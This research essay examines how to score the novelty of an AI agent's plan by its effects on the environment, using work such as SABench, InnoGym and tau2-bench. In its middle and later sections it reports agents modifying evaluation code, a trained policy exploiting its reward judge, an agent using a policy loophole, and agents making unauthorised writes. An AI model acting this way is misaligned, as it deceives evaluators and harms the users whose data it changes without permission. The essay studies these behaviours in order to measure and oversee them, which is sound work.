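# Measuring how novel an agent's plan is by its effects on the environment

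## What it means for a plan to be novel in its effects

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act in a complex environment, with little human input, to reach a goal. Most current agents are language models with tools for tasks such as reading and sending email, editing files, running code and making bookings. Two agents given the same task often approach it differently, and one can measure the difference by comparing either the wording of their plans or the plans' effects on the environment. A plan is novel in its effects when it changes the environment in a way that earlier plans for similar tasks did not. Researchers in reinforcement learning, automated planning and evolutionary search have built parts of a score for this kind of novelty, but nobody appears to have validated a complete score for language-model agents.

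Suppose Priya asks an office assistant to move Thursday's budget review from 10 am to 2 pm. The assistant looks up the event, checks that 2 pm is free and changes the start time. That sequence of actions is its *plan*, whether the assistant has carried it out or only proposed it. The *trajectory* records what the assistant wrote and did during the run, and what the calendar software returned. The *environment state* is everything true of the surroundings at one moment, such as the calendar entries, the messages in the mailbox, the access permissions and which programs are running. An *effect* is a difference in that state that the plan caused, such as the review's new start time. A *side effect* is an effect that the user did not ask for.

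Even moving a calendar event requires a judgment about which changes are effects and which are side effects. *AuthorityLens* (2026) specifies the outcome of this task as the same event at the new time, with other events and sharing permissions unchanged and no invitations sent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, likewise counts unrequested reschedule invitations to outside partners as a violation when the user asked only to move the meeting. Many people, however, would expect attendees to be told the new time. The benchmark's designers accept that their boundary is a default that can be audited, and that other boundaries are possible.

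A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so the assistant will produce somewhat different plans if it is given the same request twenty times. The *base model* is the model before further training or search, and its usual behaviour is a natural baseline for a plan. The *reference set* is the collection of runs used for the comparison, which can be earlier runs, human solutions or runs of the base model. A *novelty score* is a number that measures how much a plan's effects differ from those in the reference set.

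### Unusual wording and unusual effects

The wording of a plan and its effects can each be ordinary or unusual, and all four combinations occur. In Priya's case they might look like this:

| | Ordinary effects | Unusual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "Change the start time to 2 pm." One field changes. | "Change the start time to 2 pm and share the calendar with the attendees." The sharing step makes Priya's whole calendar public on the web. |
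| Unusual text | "Make a copy of the review at 2 pm, then delete the original." The calendar again holds one review, at 2 pm. | "Write a script that keeps the review clear of conflicts." The review moves, and a program stays behind that goes on moving it for months. |

An agent takes the copy-and-delete route in a trajectory printed in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026). Following a "safe reschedule" rule, it creates a replacement for an event called "Wine Awakening" and then deletes the original. Whether the effect is ordinary depends on how much detail one compares. Someone checking only which events fall on which day would see nothing odd. But the replacement is a different record, and the agent left its attendee list empty, so the run would fail the "same event" requirement in *AuthorityLens*.

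Grading agents by effects alone is established practice. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a simulated office of five databases and marked a task as correct when the final databases matched the expected ones, whatever path the agent took. One agent tried to add a task to a board called "Front End", got an error because the board's name was "Front end", then tried again and passed. A grader that compared tool calls might have failed it for the extra call. However, each WorkBench task has a single correct final state, so the grade doesn't distinguish a common wrong state from one that nobody has seen before.

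### Size, harm, extremity and diversity

A large change can be routine. An office's archiving job may move several thousand old events every January, and nobody would call that novel, whereas switching one calendar from private to public alters a single value and may never have happened before. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, show the two coming apart in a grid world, a toy environment of square cells, with a key and a door. The observation codes each cell as a number, 10 for the agent and 5 for the key. If one rewards an exploring agent for the size of each change (the square root of the summed squared differences between successive observations), walking about beats picking up the key, because every step shifts a 10. Their own reward depends on rarity:

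$$r = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

where $N(s')$ counts visits to the resulting state and $N(c)$ counts occurrences of that particular change. Under this reward picking up the key comes out highest. Part of the trouble with the size reward is the arbitrary coding. Had the key been a 20, size would have favoured it too, while the counts would have stayed the same. Impact measures, which put a number on how much an agent changed its environment, sit on the size side of this line.

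Novelty is also separate from harm. The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will probably knock over the vase in its way. If it does so on every run, the hundredth broken vase is as bad as the first but no longer novel. Something similar happens with office agents. Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that 15.2% included a write (an action that changes stored data) outside what the user had authorised, as did 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. Email replies, ticket comments and calendar cancellations were among the most frequent. A novelty score that used those runs as its reference set would rate many of these writes as familiar. As the paper points out, its measure records breaches of permission, not whether they caused harm. A plan can also be novel and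 harmless, as when an assistant moves the review and attaches a map that no earlier run had attached.

Novelty also differs from an extreme result on the task's own scale. Change Priya's request to "find the earliest slot that all seven of us can make". Most runs settle on Thursday and one finds Monday. Monday is an outstanding result, and the run reached it by altering the same field as all the others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, a benchmark of engineering and scientific problems, keep the two on separate axes. For a solution $s$ they define

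$$G(s) = V(s) - V^{*}_{\text{known}}, \qquad N(s) = C(s)\cdot \min_{h \in S_{\text{known}}} D(s,h)$$

Here $V$ is performance, $V^{*}_{\text{known}}$ is the best performance among the known solutions $S_{\text{known}}$, and $D$ is a distance between two solutions. $C(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is valid and 0 otherwise. A solution with high gain $G$ and low novelty $N$ is typically a refinement of an existing method, while one with near-zero gain and high novelty is a different method that performs about as well as the best known one.

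Applying the formula to effects would require replacing their distance, which compares methods, and removing the factor $C(s)$. This factor sets the novelty of every invalid solution to zero, which makes sense for rewarding innovation, but a failed run still changes the environment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of two coding agents that both fail, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire Git branch (a line of development in a project's version history). Multiplying by $C(s)$ would give both a score of zero.

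The confusion with diversity is the commonest, and the vocabulary of the field encourages it. Diversity belongs to a set; as *Mind the Gap* (2025) observes, a single entity cannot be diverse. A single plan can be novel. Yet the benchmark that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, built under that name tests whether a model can give several distinct, good answers to one prompt, which is a question about diversity. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, write the two down side by side. Leaving out the average over prompts, and with $d$ as the dissimilarity of two responses,

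$$\text{diversity} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(y, y')\,], \qquad \text{novelty} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{y^{\text{ref}} \in \mathcal{R}} d(y, y^{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the model under test and $\mathcal{R}$ holds reference responses from a base model. Five plans that reschedule Priya's meeting in five well-worn ways are diverse and not novel. Five identical copies of a plan nobody has tried before are novel, with a diversity of zero. Their results show a mild case of spread without novelty: on scales from 1 to 5, with a language model as judge, ordinary sampling from the unmodified models averaged 1.92 for diversity and 1.00, the lowest possible mark, for novelty.

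### Novel compared with what

Every formula for novelty above depends on a reference set, so changing the set can change whether the same plan counts as novel. Without a reference set, the score has no meaning. For example, the *InnoGym* formula assigns infinite novelty to any valid solution of a problem with no known solutions. The score is infinite because the reference set is empty, so we learn little about the solution from it.

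Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, show how much the choice of reference set matters. They gave language-model agents ten machine-learning competitions and compared each attempt with the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run and with the public notebooks that human competitors had posted (between 877 and 3,747 per competition). The distinction comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who separated ideas new to their author from ideas new to history. Compared with their own earlier attempts, the agents became less novel as a run went on, because they turned from exploring to refining. Compared with the human notebooks, the agents' solutions were more novel than those of medal-winning humans but performed worse.

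A report of a novelty score has to name the reference set, because the same plan can be new relative to one set and familiar relative to another. Bhushan and colleagues treat historical novelty as a special case of personal novelty, since whatever is new to the community must first be new to the agent. This holds when an idea first appears, but it doesn't hold for scores. If an agent repeats its own solution that no human has produced, the solution is still novel relative to humans but not relative to the agent's earlier attempts. The same will happen with effects. If an assistant publishes private calendars in a third of its runs, the effect is familiar to anyone who reads its logs but new to an office that has only had human secretaries.

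### Why anyone would want the number

One reason is search. Developers often have a model produce many candidate plans and keep the one that scores best, a procedure known as best-of-n. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a framework paper with no new model experiments, sets out how this can make behaviour that is rare under the base model common in the selected output. Whether the search finds a rare plan depends on the plan's probability under the base model, $p$, and the number of independent draws, $n$. The chance of at least one appearance is

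$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the base model produces a plan once in a thousand attempts, the chance that the plan appears at least once is about 10% in 100 draws and 63% in 1,000. If the scorer ranks that plan above all others, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears. Someone who has watched the base model for weeks may never have seen the behaviour that the system with search now shows on most tasks. Somebody should examine that behaviour, whether it is an ingenious solution or a trick that exploits a flaw in the scorer.

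The other reason comes from evaluation. Most agent benchmarks report only pass or fail, and Kirgis and colleagues collect cases where that was not enough. In these cases, agents modified evaluation code and exploited bugs in scoring functions in ways the designers did not foresee. Checks on the final state and on permissions help, but somebody must specify beforehand which state is correct or which writes are allowed. This does not work for side effects, because there tend to be many more of them than anyone can list, as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, observes. A novelty score needs only a record of past outcomes, not a list of bad ones, so in principle it could flag a change that nobody had thought to forbid. It could not show whether the change was bad. It would also miss familiar failures, so it could only work alongside the permission checks.

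### From a run to a score

Most of the procedure already exists in *novelty search*, an evolutionary method that ignores reward and keeps the policies whose behaviour differs most from that of the others. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) describes how a policy runs and takes the system through a series of states, which sensors turn into observations. A function then condenses the observations into a *behaviour descriptor*, a list of features that represents the run. The descriptors lie in a space that some papers call the *outcome space*, and a policy's novelty is the average distance from its descriptor to the $k$ nearest others. In an office, unlike in most simulators, other people are changing the environment at the same time, so the procedure also needs a *baseline*, a state to compare with the actual one to isolate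 what the agent did. *SafeLife 1.0* measures side effects as deviation from a baseline state.

For Priya's assistant the steps run in this order:

1. Record. Save the environment state before and after the run and list the differences, the *state diff*: the review moved to 2 pm, the calendar became public, and a colleague accepted an unrelated invitation.
2. Subtract a baseline. The colleague would have accepted anyway, so that entry comes off the list.
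3. Choose features. The descriptor might hold the number of events moved, the people contacted and the permissions changed.
4. Compare. Set the descriptor beside those of the reference set, say the assistant's last 500 rescheduling runs.
5. Score. Turn the comparison into a number, such as the average distance to the ten nearest runs.
6. Validate. Test whether people who know the office agree that the high-scoring runs changed it in unfamiliar ways, and whether meaningless variation, such as a random event identifier, can push the score up.

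## Why scores based on text are not enough

Developers already have the text of a plan, but they have to do extra work to record the environment's state before and after each run. Most published measures of novelty and diversity for language models therefore compare texts, in one of three ways.

*Word overlap* counts the short word sequences that two texts share. If $G_2(a)$ is the collection of two-word sequences, or bigrams, in text $a$, the bigram distance is

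$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|G_2(a) \cap G_2(b)|}{|G_2(a) \cup G_2(b)|}$$

The ordinary plan for Priya's meeting is "Change the start time to 2 pm". "Reschedule the review so that it begins at 2 pm" has the same effect, but the two plans share only one of their 14 distinct bigrams, "2 pm", so the distance between them is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. "Change the start time to 2 pm and share the calendar with the attendees" makes Priya's calendar public, but it contains all six of the ordinary plan's bigrams among its 13, so its distance is only 1 − 6/13, or 0.54. The harmless rewording therefore scores as much more unusual than the plan that makes the calendar public.

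*Embedding distance* should cope better with synonyms. An embedding model turns a text $a$ into a list of numbers $E(a)$, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine distance,

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{E(a)\cdot E(b)}{\|E(a)\|\,\|E(b)\|}$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. However, a long plan still becomes a single list, so one sentence about sharing a calendar may hardly move it.

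The third way is to use a language model as a *judge*. The model reads two texts, or their summaries, and uses a rubric to rate how much their methods differ. The rubric can include an instruction to ignore wording.

### Shared set-up and paraphrase

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such measures against human judgment. They studied diversity within sets of mathematical solutions rather than novelty, but a novelty score could use the same distances. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions differed meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint (coordinate or classical geometry, for example).

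For each of 20 competition problems, the researchers selected four pairs of model-written solutions, two pairs with the same approach and two with different ones. Two of 17 annotators independently labelled each of the 80 pairs. Their labels agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Random labels would agree on about half the pairs, so human judgment is an imprecise standard for some kinds of problem.

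Bigram distance and cosine distance made errors in both directions, and Lee and colleagues trace these errors to two causes. One is that solutions to the same problem restate the same conditions, take the same first steps and format the answer in the same way. At the median problem, a word in one solution appeared on average in 61.2% of the correct solutions. Both distances were much worse at telling different approaches from identical ones on problems with more overlap than that.

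The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions while keeping the approach, for instance by turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. These local changes alone pushed pairs with the same approach farther apart than pairs with different approaches. Also changing the whole presentation from verbose to compact added little distance.

Agents' plans probably have both problems. Nearly every plan for Priya's meeting will include looking up the event and checking the 2 pm slot, and agents can describe those steps in many ways.

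### Telling two approaches from three

Eighty pairs are too few for a large comparison, so Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. Early prompts produced too many groups because the model separated solutions that differed only in notation or formatting. The final prompt includes a list of differences to ignore and an instruction to merge doubtful cases. With this prompt, GPT-5.2's labels matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed. The main conclusions also held when Claude Sonnet 5 was used instead.

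The researchers then built a tiered test from these groups. Each comparison uses two sets of four solutions, and one set covers exactly one more approach than the other. A metric passes if it scores the more varied set higher, which a random metric would do half the time. Tier 1 compares one approach with two, Tier 2 compares two with three, and Tier 3 compares three with four.

All five metrics did well in Tier 1 but substantially worse in Tiers 2 and 3. Two were designed for mathematics. One counts distinct equations, and the other uses a language model to break each solution into steps before comparing embeddings. In a separate test on single pairs, the step-by-step metric did no better than bigram overlap. The drop in the higher tiers also appeared with other embedding models and with harder problems.

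Measuring novelty is the harder version of the task, because a reference set of 500 rescheduling runs already contains several ways to move a meeting, and the score has to identify a further one. The tiered design could also be used to test scores based on effects.

### What happens when training rewards the score

Someone who has a diversity score may want to train on it. Lee and colleagues tested this with two small models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Their outcome measure, Cov@16, is the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. If the judge sorts $M$ correct solutions into groups of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$, the estimate is

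$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

An approach that turns up once in 64 solutions adds only 0.25, so the measure favours models that use their approaches evenly. Averaged over 150 problems, the results after 100 training steps were:

| Training | Reward | Cov@16, 3B model | Cov@16, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.302 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | Correct answers only | 1.786 | 1.761 |
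| DQO | Also spread between embeddings | 1.853 | 1.508 |
| DIVER-TD | Also low word overlap | 1.519 | 1.524 |
| DIVER-ED | Also distinct equations | 1.884 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. Training on correctness alone also caused a fall, so the diversity rewards weren't responsible for all of it, but they didn't prevent it. Across three random seeds for the 3B model, the diversity methods were indistinguishable from plain GRPO. For the 7B model, all three diversity methods scored below GRPO, but without repeated runs it is unclear how much of that gap is due to chance.

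Meanwhile, the quantities that DIVER rewarded did not decline. Between steps 25 and 100, the textual diversity of the model's solutions rose, and 80.6% of the rise came from greater variation in how the model wrote solutions that used the same approach.

Rewarding a model for the variety that a judge counts can fail to preserve that variety. Lee and colleagues used a cheaper judge, an open Qwen3.5 model, in training the 3B model. A correct solution in a group of $n$ earned a bonus such as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so rarer approaches earned larger bonuses. Cov@16 fell by 18%, from 2.031 to 1.657, when measured by that judge. It fell by 38%, from 2.302 to 1.426, when measured by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. That is well below the 1.786 for plain GRPO. The Qwen judge had counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 before training but counted more afterwards, and the researchers conclude that the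 policy had learned to exploit the preferences of the judge that rewarded it. They ran this experiment at only one model size, so it shows that this failure can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

### From solutions to actions

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, not from action in an environment. A written solution contains the whole argument, so a good enough reader could in principle find everything relevant in it, but a plan leaves out most of the environment. Depending on the software's settings, "Share the calendar with the attendees" may give six colleagues read access or put the calendar on the public web, and even a judge that understood the sentence perfectly couldn't tell which. The probability that the base model assigns to an action has the same limitation, because it can be high or low whatever the action's effects.

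A trajectory contains more than a plan because it also includes the environment's responses. *Divergent Paths* (2026) represents an agent's run by embeddings of its actions and of those responses. It leaves out the agent's written reasoning, which added no information about whether the run would pass or fail. This is a reason to look at what an agent did rather than at its account of it. But the result covers only passing or failing, and the environment's responses may not show what changed. A calendar program, for example, may return "event updated" whichever field the agent changed.

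One can also drop the prose altogether. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) does this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One of its descriptors gives the share of a run's $T$ actions that belong to each of 15 types, such as opening a container or picking something up:

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{type}(a_t) = c_k]$$

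Some measures use an agent's actions instead of its text, such as the share of its movements that go to each location. Rewording the agent's reasoning cannot change these numbers, but they miss differences in what the actions do to the environment. An agent that picks up a knife gets the same action counts as one that picks up a mug, even though they leave the kitchen in different states.

### Scores that compare agents' methods

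Two studies from the previous section have already applied novelty scores to agents, and both compare descriptions of methods. In *InnoGym*, Zhang and colleagues first have a coding agent read a solution's entire code repository and write a structured summary and pseudocode. GPT-5 then compares two solutions on six dimensions: problem framing, methodology, model architecture, experiment design, optimisation and data processing. It rates each dimension from 0 (completely similar) to 4 (completely different), and the distance is the average rescaled to 100:

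$$D(s_1,s_2) = \frac{100}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{d_k(s_1,s_2)}{4}$$

This is the $D$ in the novelty formula given earlier, and each task has between one and seven known solutions to compare with.

Zhang and colleagues tested the distance on 50 triplets from EquiBench, a collection of programs that behave identically. Each triplet held a base program, a copy with superficial changes such as renamed variables, and a version with a different algorithm or implementation. The average distance from the base program was 1.00 for the superficial copies and 9.75 for the other versions. Three graduate students scored eight of the triplets, and their ranking matched the automatic one in six. Zhang and colleagues also tested three triplets of published AI methods, each from a different field and rated by a different doctoral student in that field. The score agreed with the student's rating for all three.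 People rated only eleven triplets in total, which is limited evidence for a score meant to cover 18 engineering and scientific tasks.

The larger problem for measuring effects is that the test rewards a score for separating programs that behave identically. A score based on output should give both variants in an EquiBench triplet a distance of zero. *InnoGym* counts the gap between 1.00 and 9.75 as a success, which is correct for a measure of method. A score based on text is also likely to miss differences in effects. Suppose an agent trains a standard model and, along the way, overwrites a dataset that other people use. Its summary would probably read like that of any standard solution, because the instructions for writing summaries exclude file paths and other low-level details.

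Bhushan and colleagues checked their scores against more human labels. They divided each run on a machine-learning competition into episodes, each starting with a new plan and ending with a valid submission. Three annotators compared 300 episodes with earlier ones from the same run and rated their novelty from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). GPT-5's ratings, based on the plans, code and summaries, had a rank correlation of 0.732 with the human ratings. The embedding distance to the nearest earlier episode reached 0.637, and two measures based on extracted lists of concepts reached 0.539 and 0.508. The smaller model GPT-OSS-120B reached only 0.544 as a judge, so using a model as a judge doesn't always work better than measuring embedding distance.

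There were too many human notebooks for a judge to read them all. Instead, a language model summarises all the code in the same way, embeddings retrieve the human solutions nearest to the agent's, and GPT-5 compares the agent's approach with these and rates it from 0 to 4.

A raw average on such a scale is hard to interpret, so Bhushan and colleagues added a cross-task calibration. They scored agents' solutions to one competition against the human notebooks from a competition with a different kind of data, such as images instead of text. These coherent solutions to the wrong problem averaged 2.39. On their actual tasks, GPT-5 with the AIDE agent framework averaged 1.42, and Qwen3-32B averaged 0.84 with AIDE and 0.80 with another framework, AIRA-Dojo. Gold-medal humans averaged 0.744.

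The researchers take this ordering to confirm that the agents' novelty is genuine and not undirected divergence. It does show that the agents stayed closer to human work than an irrelevant solution would. But it also shows that irrelevance raises the score, so irrelevance could account for some of the difference between 0.744 and 1.42. The calibration is still worth copying, because without it a reader couldn't tell whether 1.42 is high.

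This study comes closer to measuring effects than *InnoGym* does, because its judge for episodes also reads the code, which changes the environment when it runs. But the same code can have different effects in different environments. For example, a command that empties a folder does nothing if the folder is already empty. Every episode in the study ends in a valid submission, and the only outcome the study records is the submission's score. Whether the code also deleted files or filled a disk does not affect the novelty rating.

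### The case for text

A score based on effects has a blind spot of its own, which is a new idea that leads to the same end state. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a good example. A child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube over. How many different towers are possible? One can count the towers separately for each colour of leftover cube and get 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Or one can notice that every tower of eight becomes exactly one arrangement of all nine once the leftover cube goes on top, so the answer is

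$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!} = 1{,}260$$

A score that compares only final answers cannot distinguish between strategies that reach the same answer. Across 80 problems, four models found 50 valid strategies that were not in the human reference set, and such a score would have missed all of them. An office agent could likewise find a much better way to reconcile seven people's calendars and still change only one start time.

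These differences have practical value too. Lee and colleagues drew 16 solutions per problem from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and took a majority vote on the answer. The vote was right 45.0% of the time when all 16 solutions followed one approach and 57.4% when they covered four. Someone searching for better methods therefore has good reason to score the text.

Text scores also need no instrumented environment, and they can be computed before the agent carries out its plan. A reviewer could use them to pick out strange proposals in time to stop them. To score a plan's effects at that stage, the reviewer would have to run it in a copy of the office or predict what it would do.

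Text scores are also usually cheap. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per trained model to have GPT-5.2 sort up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems. The cost rises when a judge has to compare each run with a long history. Bhushan and colleagues gave their judge all earlier episodes every time, and had to drop the oldest code once the material passed 128,000 tokens (word fragments). For large evaluations, they recommend running an embedding search first so that the judge reads only the closest matches.

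## Recording what a plan changed

A score based on effects can compare only recorded changes, and the agent's own account is not a reliable record. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Many benchmarks inspect the outcome only to decide whether the agent succeeded. A novelty score needs a fuller record, because nobody knows in advance which changes will be unusual.

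### Checks against an expected end state

Benchmarks usually grade an outcome as WorkBench does, by comparing it with a result their designers specified beforehand. A case from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, shows why this cannot work for novelty. An airline customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow this, so the benchmark counts refusal as the correct response. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead used two other rules, which let basic economy passengers change cabin and passengers in higher cabins change flights. It upgraded the booking first and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers had not anticipated the solution.

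Anthropic presents this behaviour in its announcement as an insightful and legitimate way to help the customer, but in the model's system card, a longer technical document, it describes the behaviour as a route to an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent. A novelty score doesn't have to settle that disagreement, because it doesn't rate effects as good or bad. But it does have to separate this run from other failures. The benchmark gives the same mark to an agent that upgrades and then modifies, one that breaks the rule outright, and one that cancels the wrong customer's ticket.

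The effect on the model's overall score is hard to isolate. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks (67.9% in a footnote elsewhere) and 87.8% on a corrected version. The corrections also fixed other problems with set-up and grading, so the gap doesn't show how often the model used a loophole.

Fixed checks can also miss harm that an agent causes in an unexpected way. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) used tasks in which an agent with command-line access does something harmful, such as copying private files. Each task came with a check for one specific result, such as a stolen file at a particular location. The researchers then varied the instructions so that the agent caused the same kind of harm in other ways. The original checks caught 8 of 44 confirmed harms and missed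 all eight runs in which only the destination folder changed. The checks were not written to cover these variations, so the result shows how narrow they are, not that they were faulty.

### Comparing snapshots

The alternative is to compute a full state diff. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use many interdependent tools, stores the state as a nested dictionary, in which labelled values sit inside other labelled values. A path of labels then identifies each value. If Priya's assistant moves the budget review and makes her calendar public, the state diff might look like this:

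| Path | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| calendar / events / budget review / start | Thursday 10:00 | Thursday 14:00 |
| calendar / sharing / visibility | private | public |

*ComplexMCP* compares the initial state, the target state and the state the agent left behind. It counts the required changes the agent made and, separately, the values that should have stayed the same but didn't.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) does something similar for business software. It runs each task in an isolated sandbox and lists every record the agent inserted, updated or deleted, across all database tables. The designer writes the task's requirements as statements about this list, such as "one event updated, with a start time of 14:00". Any change that the requirements don't cover counts as a side effect, and the task then scores zero. A novelty score could use the same list without that rule, because the list includes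 changes the designer didn't foresee.

The form of the diff depends on how the software identifies records. The diff for the copy-and-delete plan shows one inserted event and one deleted event, while the diff for the ordinary plan shows one updated field.

Snapshots miss changes that the agent makes and then undoes. In the airline case, Anthropic notes that the model could downgrade the cabin again after changing the flights. The booking would then show the original cabin and new flights, just as it would after a forbidden direct modification. Payment records might still reveal the difference. An office assistant could also make Priya's calendar public for ten minutes, let an outside scheduling service read it, and make it private again. The two snapshots would match, even though a stranger might have copied the whole calendar.

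They also miss anything outside the area they cover. One of the plans for Priya's meeting left behind a program that keeps moving the review for months. A diff of the calendar database would show the review's new time but not the program, because that runs elsewhere.

### Logging each write

An ordered log of writes solves the problem of undone changes. SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, works from such a log. Its 201 tasks come from 47 templates, and each task specifies an initial state, the writes that the user has authorised and, for most tasks, the conditions for success. After a run, a program reduces every successful write to five items:

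$$(\text{tool},\ \text{action},\ \text{entity},\ \text{fields},\ \text{external})$$

For the ordinary plan, the entry would record that the agent used the calendar to change the start time of one occurrence of the budget review, and that the change didn't reach anyone outside the office. The program ignores reads, failed calls and calls that change nothing, so neither the agent's wording nor its unsuccessful attempts affect the log.

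The program then replays the writes in order on the initial state and can check the goal in the final state. Anyone with the log can repeat this without access to the live software. They could also stop the replay after each write and see the calendar while it was public.

Finally, the program removes the authorised writes. What remains is the *collateral damage* of trajectory $\tau$:

$$CD(\tau) = \mathrm{set}(W(\tau)) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

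Here $W(\tau)$ is the sequence of successful writes and $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the writes the user authorised. The only bookkeeping $A_{\text{implicit}}$ allows is marking an email as read when the agent also replies to, forwards or otherwise handles it.

A novelty score would need a little more detail. The five items include which fields changed but not their new values, so moving the review to 2 pm looks the same as moving it to 2 am. SABench can leave out the values because it checks them separately in the replayed state. Turning the sequence into a set also discards order and repetition, so five identical replies to one email count once. The original tool calls still contain all this information, so a score could use it.

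A log is easiest to build when each tool call makes one known change. Office tools mostly work like this, but a coding agent can run a script that edits hundreds of files without naming any of them in the command. *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges that a version for coding agents would have to extract the writes from diffs. The recorder would need to take snapshots between commands.

### Unauthorised writes and novel writes

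In SABench, 12.8% of goal-reaching runs included an unauthorised write, and most of these runs were on tasks with ambiguous requests. In 45 tasks, the request fits more than one object. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any write is a violation. These tasks have no success conditions, so the program counts the goal as reached whatever the agent does. They account for 192 of the 252 goal-reaching runs with an unauthorised write. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 goal-reaching runs (4.1%) included one.

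An unauthorised write can be very common. The models acted before asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, so a wrong guess about Alice's email would hardly be novel. In another task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault, and the office also has an open ticket about the same fault. Four of the 11 models replied to the client and then added an unauthorised comment to the ticket, so if those 11 runs are the reference set, more than a third of them contain the comment. An authorised change can also be novel, such as the one the assistant makes if Priya is the first person in her office to ask for a public calendar.

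The two labels also depend on different choices. The share of runs with violations fell from 15.2% to 13.3% when the researchers allowed extra operations on any object the user had already authorised the agent to change, and to 7.6% when they counted only writes visible outside the office. Neither rule changes the log, so neither would change a novelty score computed from it. Three annotators judged 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, and they were unsure where permission ended in 75 of 318 ratings. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

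The traces of all the runs are public, so someone could use them to try out a novelty score. Each task has 11 runs, one from each model, which is enough to find writes that only one model made but not to show how often any one model makes them.

### Money, permissions and messages

It is easy to leave out effects that seem incidental to the task, such as the computing power an agent uses, any money it spends, and any permissions or accounts it acquires. Anthropic's guide suggests tracking turns, tool calls, tokens and time taken. These figures measure what the agent consumed, but they don't include new permissions or accounts.

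A record of a plan's financial effects should include transactions and outstanding debts as well as the final balance. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Its score is its final bank balance, which Anthropic reports as $4,967.06 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $3,838.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two agents could finish with the same balance even if one sold snacks steadily and the other left its suppliers unpaid.

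Permissions can remain in place after the step that required them. In the messaging application in *ComplexMCP*, an agent may have to turn on network acceleration, unblock the contact and obtain a privilege before it can send a message. A record of the message alone would show nothing unusual, so the snapshots need to include access settings to show whether the contact is still unblocked and the agent still holds the privilege.

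Messages that leave the system are harder still, because the office cannot observe or reverse what recipients do with them. SABench marks each write that reaches an outside party, and 170 of the 421 unauthorised writes did so. The record should also include the actual recipients. Setia and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent sends a slide deck to the group the user named. The trajectory looks routine, but the group includes an outside address. A recorder would have to look up the members when the deck is sent, since the list may change later.

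### Delayed effects and information read

Some changes look small until something depends on them. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied agents that damage correct work after someone falsely blames it for a fault. To measure the damage, they replay a fixed set of later events $\mathcal{E}$ on the final state $x$ and calculate the share that fail:

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mathbf{1}[e(x) = \text{fail}]$$

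In one task, the agent removes a website's security certificate from its configuration. A state diff shows one missing setting. The replay attempts 60 secure connections to the site, all of which succeed with the certificate in place and fail without it.

Replaying later events reveals consequences that have not yet occurred when the agent stops, but the designers choose those events before the run, so the replay will miss any delayed effect that nobody thought to test. The single number $H$ also doesn't show which events failed. A novelty score would need the full list of failed events, since one plan could break half of the events and another plan the other half.

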